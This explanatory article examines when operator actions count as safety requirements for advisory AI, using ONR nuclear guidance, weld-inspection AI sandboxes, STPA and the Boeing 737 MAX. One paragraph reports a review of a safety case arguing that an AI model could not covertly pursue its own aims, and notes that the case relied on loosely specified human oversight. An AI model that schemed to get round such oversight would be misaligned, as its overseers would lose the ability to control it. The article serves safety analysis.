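# Operator procedures as safety requirements for human-AI decision systems

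## Safety cases, safety requirements and AI that advises people

An AI decision-support system is one whose output affects the world only through a person who decides whether to act on it. An example is software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray of a weld. It cannot repair the weld or shut down the plant, so its value depends on what the inspector does with the marks. The inspector is the system's operator, the person who reads the output and acts on it. The company, hospital or agency that runs the system and employs the operator is the operating organisation. Operator procedures are the instructions to the inspector on which images to open, when to disagree with the software and whom to tell.

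High-hazard industries have long set safety requirements for hardware and software before letting anyone depend on them. It matters in practice whether the operator's expected actions, and the procedures that prescribe them, also count as safety requirements, because requirements, unlike mere expectations, need supporting evidence. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this question comes from the regulation of dangerous industrial plants, particularly by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

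### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as the hot radioactive water in a reactor's cooling circuit. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A thicker pipe lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, carries over risk bands from older British guidance. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable; below 1 in a million it is broadly acceptable; in between it is tolerable. A tolerable risk may still be unlawful, because the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this duty as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The employer must keep reducing the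 risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, meaning that the money, time or trouble it required would far outweigh the safety gained. If a second inspector would catch more cracks, the operating organisation must either hire one or show why doing so would be grossly disproportionate.

The organisation gives that account in its safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The consultancy NCC Group (2026) traces the idea to Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 accident that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Offshore companies must now submit a safety case showing that they have identified their major accident hazards and that the risks are ALARP. In the nuclear industry, condition 23 of the site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for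 any operation that may affect safety.

ONR expects a safety case to link its claims to evidence through arguments. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, defines a claim as a statement that can be shown to be true or false, an argument as the explanation of why the claim is true, and evidence as the facts that give confidence in it. For a weld, the claim might be that inspection will find any crack before it can cause a leak. The argument might be that cracks in this steel take many years to grow from a visible size to a dangerous one, and that inspectors look every few years, so they will examine each crack more than once before it becomes dangerous. The evidence would have to include measurements of crack growth and trials in which inspectors examined welds with known flaws. ONR's examples of evidence include human performance data alongside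 calculations and test results.

ONR announced updated advice on safety cases in June 2026 (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026) and aims to finalise its revised safety assessment principles in December 2026 (*Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026).

### Requirements on equipment, on function and on people

A safety requirement is a condition that must be met for the safety case's claim about risk to hold. Technical requirements cover how equipment is built and how it performs, for example how sharp the X-ray images must be, or that nobody may retrain the software once it has passed its tests. Functional requirements specify what the system must do, regardless of its parts, such as finding cracks above a certain size in a certain type of weld. Operational requirements specify how people must use the system, for example that a qualified inspector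 must open every marked image before signing the inspection record.

Equipment requirements and operational requirements depend on one another. If the function calls for a given detection rate, designers can reach it with better software, more human inspection, or both, but any work they take away from the software has to go to a person. An operational requirement therefore covers the part of the function that the equipment does not perform, and if nobody writes the requirement down, that part is left unassigned.

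ONR does not divide requirements in quite this way, but the 2022 guide includes "claims on human action" among the requirements that an organisation must put into practice, alongside operating limits and maintenance regimes. Under the ONR draft of 2026, the safety case should identify the procedures and instructions that people need to follow, and the supervision and training behind them. So in British nuclear practice a human action can be a safety requirement. Safety engineers call a measure that people carry out under instructions an administrative control. But not every line of a procedure is a safety requirement, because much of any procedure is paperwork and good habit that the claim about risk does not depend on.

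### Advice and automatic control

A reactor's automatic shutdown system measures a temperature or a pressure and drops the control rods when the reading passes a set limit. Equipment performs every step, so engineers can test the system from end to end. With decision support, a person comes between the software's output and its effect. That person may catch a wrong output before it causes harm, and a correct output protects nobody until the person acts on it, so testing the software alone cannot show how well the two perform together. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, recommends that analysts examine the whole system, including the roles of its people, before the AI component. Adelard also warns that operators may have to act as supervisors who diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge, a demanding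 task for someone whose trade is welding or radiography.

Three terms describe how closely a person is involved in what the AI decides:

- **Human-in-command**: a person holds the decision and chooses whether, when and how far to use the AI. Its output is one piece of evidence among others.
- **Human-in-the-loop**: the AI proposes a result in each case, and nothing follows until a person approves or changes it.
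- **Human-on-the-loop**: the AI's results take effect by themselves, while a person watches and can step in.

The terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" are not used consistently. The Nuclear Institute, a professional body for the nuclear sector, lists codifying the two principles as work for its AI group. Roughly, they differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the case waits for that person to act, whereas with a human on the loop, the AI's result stands.

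### An AI that reads inspection data for cracks

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator and companies work through a new technology together before anyone deploys it. Britain's two main nuclear regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, ran one on AI and published the results in 2023 as *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. One of its two applications was an AI that would interpret plant inspection data to support the claim that inspection finds defects before components fail.

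The workshop began by assuming that the AI would be "offline", a tool whose output was "unable to affect the plant without human action". Participants thought someone might later propose AI for decisions without a human step, and they wanted experience first from uses with no safety significance.

According to the task statement, human inspectors supported by modelling also currently achieve "around 90% probability of detection", which would mean that they miss about one defect in ten. The regulators gave no source for this figure and did not specify the defect size, material or inspection technique. The workshop took the figure as a premise, and it should not be read as a measurement of inspectors' performance.

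The regulators considered two roles for the AI. As an advisor, it would recommend things for inspection. As a supervisor, it would also rule things out, and inspectors would skip them. The supervisor role is attractive because inspections can expose people to radiation, but it fits awkwardly with the offline assumption. Although the AI still cannot act directly on the plant, its output can cause an inspection to be skipped without any human having to act.

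ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a more concrete set-up from a second sandbox. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed that an AI make the first assessment of weld radiographs. The AI would look for pores, wormholes (long, tube-like cavities) and lack of fusion, and sort the films into those it clears and those with an unacceptable defect. A qualified radiographer would review every film with a defect that calls for action, but would review the cleared films only periodically. The table compares this proposal with the 2023 workflows and classifies the degree of human involvement in each by what happens if the person does nothing.

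| Arrangement | What people do | Human involvement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyses the inspection report for an expert panel | The panel weighs it with the other inspection results and decides | In command | ONR and the Environment Agency |
| AI bypasses the panel and makes separate decisions | People can review the decisions | In the loop if the review comes first, otherwise on the loop | ONR and the Environment Agency |
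| AI decides continuously from monitoring data | Nobody reviews the decisions | None of the three | ONR and the Environment Agency |
| AI finds a defect that calls for action on a weld film | A radiographer reviews every such film | In the loop | ONR |
| AI clears a weld film | A radiographer reviews cleared films periodically | On the loop | ONR |

The weld proposal appears twice in the table because the same radiographer, using the same AI on the same shift, is in the loop for flagged films and on the loop for the rest. Calling the whole arrangement "human-in-the-loop" would be misleading about the unflagged films, which are where a missed defect would be.

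The proposal's target is a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at 95% confidence, which ONR calls the current industry standard. To meet it, test results must give 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least 90%. If all flaws were equally hard to see, 29 detections in 29 attempts would be just enough. The 2023 figure was also 90, but it describes what people supposedly achieve now, while the 2026 figure is a goal for a system that would take over much of their reading.

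Such filters already exist outside the sandbox. EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, reports field trials of an AI that reviews inspection data before human analysts do. It flagged about 3% of the data on average, even though its developers had tuned it to err towards detection. If analysts look only at the flagged data, no human reviews the other 97%.

### From a missed crack to harm

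Suppose a pipe that carries radioactive coolant has a cracked weld. The crack shows faintly on the radiograph, but the AI marks the image as acceptable.

If the procedure requires the inspector to read every film, the inspector may still find the crack, though perhaps with less chance of doing so if they already know that the AI found nothing. If it requires only a sample of the cleared films, the inspector can find the crack only if its film is in the sample. If the inspector misses the crack, engineers rely on the signed record to put the pipe into service or leave it there, and the next chance to find the crack is the next inspection, which may be years away. Pressure and temperature changes can make the crack grow until the pipe leaks. ONR names a leak of radioactive material as the main hazard in the weld proposal and notes that it can lead, directly or indirectly, to a nuclear safety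 hazard.

Even then, harm to people is not certain. ONR expects nuclear plant to have defence in depth, a series of independent barriers at five levels, from cautious design to emergency response, so that a later level makes up for the failure of an earlier one. In some of the cases the second sandbox examined, other steps in the workflow partly made up for a failure of the AI. A modest inspection may be acceptable if later barriers can make up for its failures in this way, but how modest it can be depends on whether those barriers are independent of it.

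The same leak can occur even when the AI works correctly. The AI flags the crack, but the inspector mistakes the mark for a scratch on the film, and the pipe goes into service. Testing the software would not reveal this failure, because the inspector made the error.

How much a safety case relies on the inspector also depends on how much credit it gives the AI. Participants in the first sandbox concluded that nobody can at present quantify the reliability of an AI component. They advised users to assume that the component has failed where the consequences of failure would be significant. A safety case based on that assumption takes no credit for the AI's clearance of a film, so a person or some other barrier has to protect against a crack on that film. The weld proposal instead sets a detection target for the AI and removes the radiographer from routine reading of the cleared films. ONR saw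 no fundamental reason why the existing regulatory framework would rule the concept out, but said acceptance would depend on the detailed design and on how much assurance goes into it. Neither sandbox produced a formal regulatory position, so both approaches remain open.

In its funding application for the second sandbox, ONR gave an operator's independent check of the AI's "sentencing" (deciding what should be done with an item) as an example of the challenges of human-AI interaction. Such a check involves several actions. The inspector may read a film before or after seeing the AI's result, open the flagged films, sample the cleared ones, reject an image too poor for anyone to judge, overrule the AI, and sign the record. Some of these actions help prevent a crack from leading to a leak, while the safety argument could do without others, so the question is which ones the safety case relies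 on.

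## When an expected operator action is a safety requirement

When an inspector works with an AI on weld films, the safety case relies on only some of the inspector's actions. One way to identify them is to imagine the inspector leaving out an action and check whether the claim about risk would still hold. It would still hold if the inspector put a film back in the wrong drawer, but not if nobody opened the films that the AI had flagged.

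In practice the dependence is harder to see, since the documents for a system mention operator actions in several places and with different force.

### Requirements, assumptions, administrative controls and warnings

The sentence "the inspector checks the AI's result" serves different purposes in different documents. In a risk calculation, it is an assumption that analysts make to arrive at a number. In the plant's working arrangements, it describes an administrative control. In the supplier's manual, it is a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and users decide what to do about it. In any document, it is a safety requirement if the claim about risk holds only when inspectors actually check.

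So the check can be both a requirement, because the risk claim depends on it, and an administrative control, because people carry it out. The sharpness of the X-ray images may also be a requirement, but it isn't an administrative control, because equipment meets it.

Assumptions need more care because some concern facts that nobody at the plant can change, such as how fast cracks grow in a given steel, while others concern things that the operating organisation decides, such as how many films an inspector reads in a shift. Engineers can measure crack growth and allow for measurement error, but they cannot require anyone to control it. If the risk claim depends on something the organisation decides, calling it an assumption only means that nobody has yet taken responsibility for keeping it true. Similarly, estimates of the risk to workers often assume certain shift patterns and hours spent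 in an area. In its draft principles of 2026, ONR wants formal control measures to reflect those assumptions and the calculated risk to allow for their failure.

Warnings provide the weakest support for a safety case. For example, "The AI may miss defects in thick welds; verify all results" does not specify who should verify, which films, by what method or by when. Unless somebody has studied what inspectors do after reading the warning, the safety case cannot include the claim that it reduces risk. It may be possible to include that claim for a procedure that the organisation wrote in response to the warning and then tried out.

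### ONR's test for administrative controls

ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, uses "administrative control" for a measure that operators carry out themselves and that, according to the safety case, will keep activities within the plant's safe operating envelope. This envelope is the range of conditions in which the safety analysis holds. In the guide, an operating rule states a limit or condition, an administrative control is what people do to comply with it, and a procedure gives written instructions for doing so.

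The definition can include actions that a safety case does not formally list as safety measures. These may be actions that equipment needs to work, such as starting a standby pump by hand, or actions that make a fault less likely or limit the harm it could do. ONR includes them because they may play much the same part in the risk calculation as safety-related equipment.

To decide whether an action needs this treatment, ONR asks whether it is reasonably foreseeable that someone will fail to complete it, and whether that failure could significantly increase risk. If both are true, the organisation should consider an administrative control. ONR puts no number on "significantly", and "should consider" leaves room for another solution. Almost every check on AI output meets the first condition, because anyone who reads hundreds of similar films will eventually miss something. The decision therefore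 depends almost entirely on the effect on risk. The table applies this second condition to the inspector's actions in the weld example.

| Action | If the inspector leaves it out | Does the risk claim depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the flagged films | The AI's correct detections have no effect | Yes, unless flagged welds stay out of service until someone clears them |
| Sample the cleared films | Some extra cracks pass, and nobody notices if the AI gets worse | Yes, if the case claims that the AI's detection rate will last |
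| Reject images too poor to judge | The AI reads images unlike those in its tests | Yes, if the case relies on those tests |
| Read the film before seeing the AI's result | The AI's verdict may sway the inspector's | Only if the case counts the two readings as separate checks |
| Overrule the AI on seeing a crack | A crack that the inspector has seen stays in service | Yes |
| Sign the record | The weld waits for a signature | No, though signing without reading is dangerous |

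These actions can differ greatly in how many cracked welds they keep out of service. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 welds have serious cracks, that the AI flags 900 of them and clears 100, and that the inspector confirms every flagged crack. The inspector also reads one in five of the cleared films and finds 90% of the cracks on them, which catches another 18 and leaves 82 cracked welds in service. Without the sampling, there would be 100. If the inspector kept sampling but stopped opening the flagged films, and those welds went into service by default, there would be 982.

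A designer can remove a safety requirement on a person by changing what happens when that person does nothing. If the plant's system holds back every flagged weld until someone clears it, an inspector who neglects a flagged weld delays the pipe but does not let a cracked one enter service.

ONR's draft principles also rank human actions. They define a safety measure as anything that delivers or contributes to a safety function, and they name human actions among the examples. The organisation sorts its safety functions by importance, from Category A for those with a principal role in nuclear safety down to Category C. It then puts each safety measure in Class 1, 2 or 3, according to the category of the function and how far the function relies on that measure. Where a person delivers or supports the function, ONR expects the organisation to identify that person's action and classify it in line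 with the whole measure. If an AI and a radiographer together make up a Class 2 inspection, the organisation must classify the radiographer's reading as well as the software. The class also determines how thoroughly the organisation must show that the measure works.

The draft uses the term "human based safety claim" for an action that makes an important contribution to reducing risk. The safety case should define the action, state what it contributes, and include it in the fault schedule, the table that lists each possible fault with the measures against it. ONR also wants organisations to look for relevant actions among people who don't work directly on the plant but make decisions with safety implications. A radiographer working at a screen fits that description fairly well.

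The draft shifts the emphasis from the earlier principles, which the 2022 guide interprets. The corresponding principle there concerned administrative controls that keep a facility within its operating rules or bring it back within them, whereas the draft focuses directly on how much the action contributes to reducing risk. The text is still a draft in autumn 2026, and ONR closed its consultation on 18 September.

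### The argument, premise by premise

British nuclear practice gives expected operator actions a place beside equipment, but a regulator's practice does not show that other fields should do the same. The general argument for advisory AI runs as follows:

1. Safety belongs to a system in use, in a particular setting, and not to its equipment or software alone.
2. A safety requirement is any condition on which the claim about the system's risk depends.
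3. An advisory AI causes or prevents harm only through what its operator does.
4. So a claim that the AI keeps risk low depends on the operator acting in certain ways.
5. Therefore those actions are safety requirements.

Most safety engineers would agree that safety is a property of the system in use. If two plants run identical software on identical films, but a radiographer looks at flagged films the next morning at one plant and a month later at the other, the plants have different risks of a leak. ONR makes the related point that a safety case does not make an installation safe unless people carry out the requirements that come from it.

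The definition of a requirement is easier to dispute, and it should cover only conditions that somebody can bring about or maintain. If it covered everything the risk claim depends on, the growth rate of cracks and the laws of physics would also be requirements, and the conclusion would be true but trivial. The argument still holds under the narrower definition, because an organisation can arrange for a radiographer to read flagged films. The narrower definition also explains why only some assumptions should become requirements. The growth rate of cracks should remain an assumption because an organisation cannot arrange for cracks to grow slowly.

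The premise about advisory AI also needs correcting, because "what its operator does" must include what the operator leaves undone. In the weld proposal that ONR examined in its second sandbox, most of the films that the AI clears go unread. If one of those films shows a crack, harm results because people did nothing, as planned. For the unread films, there is no expected operator action to make a requirement, so the risk claim depends on the AI's detection rate and any later barriers the plant has.

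An expected operator action is a safety requirement when the organisation can bring it about and the risk claim would fail without it. If another barrier would contain the harm just as well, the action may be only good practice.

When a safety case depends on an operator action, the organisation must find evidence that people perform it, and must review the safety case when it changes the conditions under which they do so. For example, if the evidence comes from inspectors who read 60 films a shift, a manager who raises the quota to 120 has changed the system, just as an engineer who replaces a sensor has, and the manager needs to know this. ONR (2026), in the consultation document for its draft principles, describes safety cases as written mainly for the organisation that runs the plant, including the staff who work directly with it. These readers will not learn about an expected action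 if it is recorded only in an analyst's spreadsheet.

### Specifying and verifying what people do

One objection is that human behaviour cannot be a requirement if engineers must be able to verify every requirement. A designer can specify a sensor's accuracy and test it on a bench, but cannot specify an inspector's attention in the same way. An inspector who does well in a trial may also do worse on a night shift.

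The objection is right about attention. "The inspector must stay alert" is useless as a requirement, because no record could show whether the inspector met it. "The inspector must hold any weld with a crack longer than 3 millimetres, within one working day of receiving the film" can be checked, because it names the person, the trigger, the act and the time limit, and the act leaves a record. ONR expects operating instructions for administrative controls to have this kind of content, including how to tell that the action has succeeded.

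Judgement is harder to write down than action, since no rule describes what every faint crack looks like. But an organisation can measure the result by giving inspectors films with known flaws, together with the AI's verdicts, and counting how many flaws they find. The statistics are the same as for the AI alone. ONR asks its inspectors to consider whether a claimed action is feasible, whether the organisation has reduced the potential for error as low as reasonably practicable, and whether people can perform the action reliably enough with the equipment, procedures and surroundings they will actually have. People vary more than sensors, so the organisation will need more trials, in more conditions, and will have to repeat them. If it still cannot find the evidence, its claim about risk is unsupported, even if it renames the requirement an "expectation".

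*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found that the argument relied on human oversight but did not adequately specify what that oversight consisted of in operational terms. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as research.

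Engineers have methods for writing requirements on people. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). STPA treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of everything that controls the process. A controller can be software, a person or a whole department. For each action a controller can take, the analysts ask when it would be hazardous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then write a constraint that requires the controller to avoid each hazardous case.

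The inspector's power to hold a weld out of service might yield these constraints:

| Type of unsafe action | In the weld example | Constraint on the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The inspector does not hold a weld whose film shows a serious crack | Hold every such weld, whatever the AI's verdict |
| The controller takes it when it is hazardous | The inspector holds a sound weld, and a repair crew receives a radiation dose for nothing | Confirm the flaw before ordering a repair |
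| The controller takes it too late | The inspector holds the weld after the pipe has returned to service | Finish the review before the pipe is released |
| The controller stops it too soon | The inspector lifts the hold before anyone has examined the repair | Keep the hold until a new examination shows that the weld is sound |

The analysts then ask why the inspector might break each constraint. Perhaps the screen shows the AI's verdict in large letters and the film only on request, or a supervisor releases all remaining welds at the end of the shift. The answers lead to further constraints on the screen's designer and the supervisor. A constraint on the inspector is therefore usually one of several, and often the last in a chain. STPA does not estimate how often people will keep to a constraint, so an organisation can use it to decide what to test but still needs to run the trials.

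### Whether the label shifts blame

Once a safety case lists the inspector's reading of a film as a requirement, a manager can say after a leak that the inspector violated that requirement. The people with the least say in how the system works would then be held responsible for its failures.

Making an operator action a safety requirement can expose operators to blame, but leaving it off the list makes this worse. If a risk calculation relies on inspectors catching the AI's errors but doesn't state this, the inspectors can still be blamed for a missed crack, and nobody has had to show that they could have found it. With a requirement, the operating organisation has to show this. In the analysis of faults that a plant's design must withstand, ONR's draft allows a safety case to claim a human action only if the person has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault, and suitable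 procedures and training. An organisation that cannot provide these has to withdraw the claim.

The wording of the requirement also matters. If the safety case depends on inspectors finding 90% of cracks, inspectors who meet the requirement exactly will miss one crack in ten. A single missed crack is therefore expected and isn't grounds for calling the inspector negligent. The objection does have force when an organisation writes "the inspector must find all cracks", because its own risk calculation includes missed cracks and the requirement can only serve to assign fault afterwards. Who carries the legal duties is a separate question that depends on the law and on the contract between the developer and the operating organisation.

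### Standards that set targets for equipment

Functional safety standards seem to give reasons not to treat human actions like equipment. IEC 61508, the general international standard in this field, covers safety functions that electrical, electronic and programmable equipment performs. Engineers who follow it assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each function, but not to a person. For a function that the equipment performs only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means an average of between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, also focuses on the technology. It classifies uses of AI partly by whether the output can lead to an automatic decision. ISO and IEC have since been working on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

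Under IEC 61508, a person can be part of a safety-related system. A note to the definition gives the example of someone who receives information from a programmable device and performs a safety action based on it, which is close to a definition of AI decision support. The standard therefore does not support the view that engineers regard human measures as background to safety requirements rather than as requirements themselves. It also states that it does not consider human factors in detail, so its silence on them reflects its limited scope.

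The target for the equipment can also depend on what operators do. Suppose a plant must make a certain accident 500 times less likely than it would be without protection. If engineers credit the operator with a factor of 10, the equipment must provide the remaining factor of 50. It may then fail in 1 of 50 demands, which falls within SIL 1. If operators actually provide a factor of only 2, the SIL 1 target is too lax, because the equipment must provide a factor of 250. It may then fail in no more than 1 of 250 demands, which falls within SIL 2. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the operator and the equipment fail independently, which is the favourable case.

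The objection establishes only the narrower point that human actions and equipment need different kinds of evidence. Both can still be safety requirements, but it would be a mistake to rate an inspector "SIL 1" because a trial produced a convenient number.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of an assumed operator action that failed in use comes from conventional automation. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 346 people in total. On both flights a false sensor reading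 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted without cause, and had rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the basis for this rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (September 2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act at once to relieve the forces on the control column, and follow procedures they knew from memory. One of those procedures was to cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser.

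Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots coped. But it did not simulate the sensor failure that could activate MCAS. On the accident flights, that failure also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. The crews had to make sense of all this shortly after take-off, while the aircraft kept pitching down.

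Crews reacted differently to the same fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The accident crew, whose manuals did not describe MCAS, used the trim switches to raise the nose more than 20 times and never cut the power. After that accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded airlines of the procedure for cutting the power. The Ethiopian crew did cut it, but by then the aircraft was flying very fast and they could not move the stabiliser by hand. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

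The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to review every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed an immediate and appropriate pilot response, and to account for all the alerts and indications a failure could produce. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, the NTSB said Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. It wanted the same review for other airliners. It also asked for better methods of validating assumptions about pilots during certification, and for diagnostic tools that would show crews more clearly which failure they faced.

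Boeing's treatment of the pilots' response as an assumption rather than a requirement only partly explains the accidents. Boeing had written its assumptions down and tested them, which is more than many organisations do for an expected human action, but it had tested them under the wrong conditions. Its own records also contained signs of trouble. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS movement and had judged the result catastrophic. Treating the response as a requirement would have helped only if it had led someone to ask whether a crew could respond as expected amid everything else the failure causes.

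Unlike an advisory AI, MCAS moved the stabiliser without waiting for a pilot's approval. An inspector with a weld film usually has hours or days, and nothing happens to the pipe in the meantime. But the problem with Boeing's simulator test also applies to weld inspection. Bad exposure can cause the AI to miss a crack, and it also makes the crack harder for the inspector to see. If researchers test inspectors by attaching false AI verdicts to clear films, they will overestimate how many of the AI's real mistakes the inspectors would catch.

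## When a safety case may rely on a person instead of an engineered safeguard

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not push the nose down when they disagree. Pilots no longer have to correct for that fault. Safety engineers generally prefer a change like this to better instructions for pilots, and many industries have formalized this preference by ranking safeguards in the order designers should consider them. A procedure for checking AI output is at or near the bottom of that ranking.

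### The order of preference

ONR's draft principles of 2026 list four kinds of safety measure, from most to least preferred:

1. passive measures, such as a concrete radiation shield, which need no signal, moving parts or power supply to work
2. active equipment that starts automatically
3. active equipment that a person has to start
4. administrative measures, such as reading a weld film

The boundaries are blurry because many devices are only partly passive. The order is based on expected reliability. A shield has few ways to fail, whereas a standby pump needs power and a working motor, and a pump that someone has to switch on also needs that person to notice the fault.

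The US Department of Defense has a similar order in MIL-STD-882E (2012), its system safety standard. Designers first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce the risk by altering the design, then add engineered safety devices, then add warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for hazards in its two most severe categories. The table compares the two orders, with possible measures against a leak from a cracked weld.

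| ONR's draft principles | Nearest step in MIL-STD-882E | In the weld example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design (a separate principle) | Eliminate the hazard | Forge the pipe in one piece, without the weld |
| Passive measure | Alter the design or add an engineered feature | Put a sleeve around the pipe to contain a leak |
| Equipment that starts automatically | Add an engineered device | Install a leak detector that closes the valves |
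| Equipment that a person starts | Add a warning device, with a procedure | Sound an alarm so that an operator closes the valves |
| Administrative measure | Provide procedures and training | Have a radiographer read the weld film |

An AI that marks suspicious films resembles a warning device in the American order, but ONR's list has no separate place for warnings. On that list, the AI and the radiographer together are closest to an administrative measure, even if the arrangement is called "AI-based inspection", because nothing happens to the weld until the radiographer holds it out of service.

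### What a low rank means

Designers start at the top of the list, but the measures there are not necessarily the most important. ONR notes that a measure near the top does not rule out others that contribute to defence in depth. A pipe with a sleeve and a leak detector still needs someone to inspect its welds, because inspection is meant to find a crack before it leaks. The radiographer's reading can therefore be a safety requirement even though it is low on the list.

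If a safety case relies on a person, the operating organisation must show that the higher-ranked options were not reasonably practicable. Fitting a sleeve to a pipe in an old plant might expose a repair crew to radiation for weeks, while a leak detector might cost little and take a day to install. A safety case that rejects the sleeve and adopts the detector could be sound, but one that adopts neither and relies on the radiographer alone would be hard to defend.

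Showing that nothing better is practicable does not show that the person can do the job. An organisation may prove that no affordable device can find a certain kind of crack, then learn from a trial that its radiographers cannot find it either. In its advice on severe accidents, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, says that if an organisation cannot support its claim about operators, it should change the plant's design or operation so that it no longer needs the claim or can replace it with one it can support.

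The preference for automatic equipment over people depends on the equipment being more reliable. Engineers can usually show this for a pressure switch, but Adelard thinks testing is unlikely to give as much confidence in AI as engineers expect of conventional software. An organisation that wants to replace radiographers with AI software that clears films without a human reader therefore cannot rely on the order of preference, even though the software counts as automatic equipment on a literal reading. It has to compare the evidence for the two, which may favour a radiographer with a measured record on known flaws.

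### The 30-minute expectation

When a fault develops quickly, ONR's draft expects safety systems to start automatically, without relying on a person. For power reactors, it also expects, in line with international practice, that no human intervention should be necessary to deliver a critical safety function for about the first 30 minutes after a fault, unless the organisation can justify an exception.

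The 2024 guide, which interprets ONR's earlier principles, explains how to apply the 30-minute figure. Suppose a cooling pump fails at noon and an alarm sounds in the control room at 12:02. The operators need 10 minutes to notice the alarm, work out what has happened and choose a response, so they are ready to act at 12:12. The safety case still may not ordinarily rely on any action by them before 12:32, 30 minutes after the alarm. If they then need 5 minutes to start a standby pump, the case can count on the pump from 12:37.

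That is soon enough if the plant can do without the pump until 12:45. If it can do without the pump only until 12:25, the operators would probably still succeed, but the safety case could not rely on them, so the designer should provide a pump that starts automatically or a larger reserve of cooling water. The 20 minutes between when the operators are ready and when the safety case may first rely on them allow for error in the estimate. If the operators needed 40 minutes to get ready, the safety case could rely on them only after 40 minutes.

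The starting point can matter more than the number of minutes. In the guide, the time runs from when equipment alerts the operators. In the draft principles, it runs from the fault itself, as it does for the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association. For most faults the two moments nearly coincide. But if an alarm sounds 20 minutes after a slow fault begins, the operators have 30 minutes under the guide and only 10 under a literal reading of the draft.

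The 30-minute figure is a design rule, meant to make designers provide safety systems large enough to cope alone while operators are under stress, surrounded by alarms and most likely to make mistakes. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, so it does not prove that operators who have 30 minutes will act correctly. ONR also warns that available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one. The rule does not apply to probabilistic risk calculations, where ONR expects analysts to use their best estimate of the time people take.

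For existing plants, the organisation can argue for an earlier action case by case. It has to explain why automatic operation is not reasonably practicable, and show that the alarm is unmistakable, the action is simple and operators practise it regularly. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who could react sooner. The driver is already controlling the load, can tell at once that something is wrong, and can always remedy it by stopping.

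A radiographer who checks an AI's verdict may have a week to read the film, far more than 30 minutes, but no alarm sounds when one of the hundreds of films the AI has cleared shows a crack. Extra time helps people who know they have a problem much more than it helps people who must first discover it.

In a control room, an AI that diagnoses faults might cut the operators' preparation from 25 minutes to 10. The safety case still could not claim operator action before 30 minutes, so the AI would widen the time margin but would not justify a smaller reserve of cooling water. To claim faster action, the organisation would have to show that the AI is reliable during plant faults. As Adelard observes, such faults typically make up a very small fraction of real operating data, so developers have few examples for training or testing the AI.

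The same principle in ONR's draft allows operators to start a safety system by hand but not to cancel its action when that action is correct. Similarly, a weld procedure could let one radiographer hold a weld that the AI has cleared but require two to release a weld that the AI has flagged. The AI will also flag sound welds, and releasing those will take extra work, but the rule adds the second radiographer where a mistake would let a crack into service.

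### Three claims for an AI component

Adelard expects the safety case to justify the system around the AI, and identifies three claims that such a case might make:

- **Tolerable failure**: even if the AI's output is wrong, the rest of the system can use it without causing a hazard.
- **Protection by other components**: the AI could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, automatic or human, prevent it.
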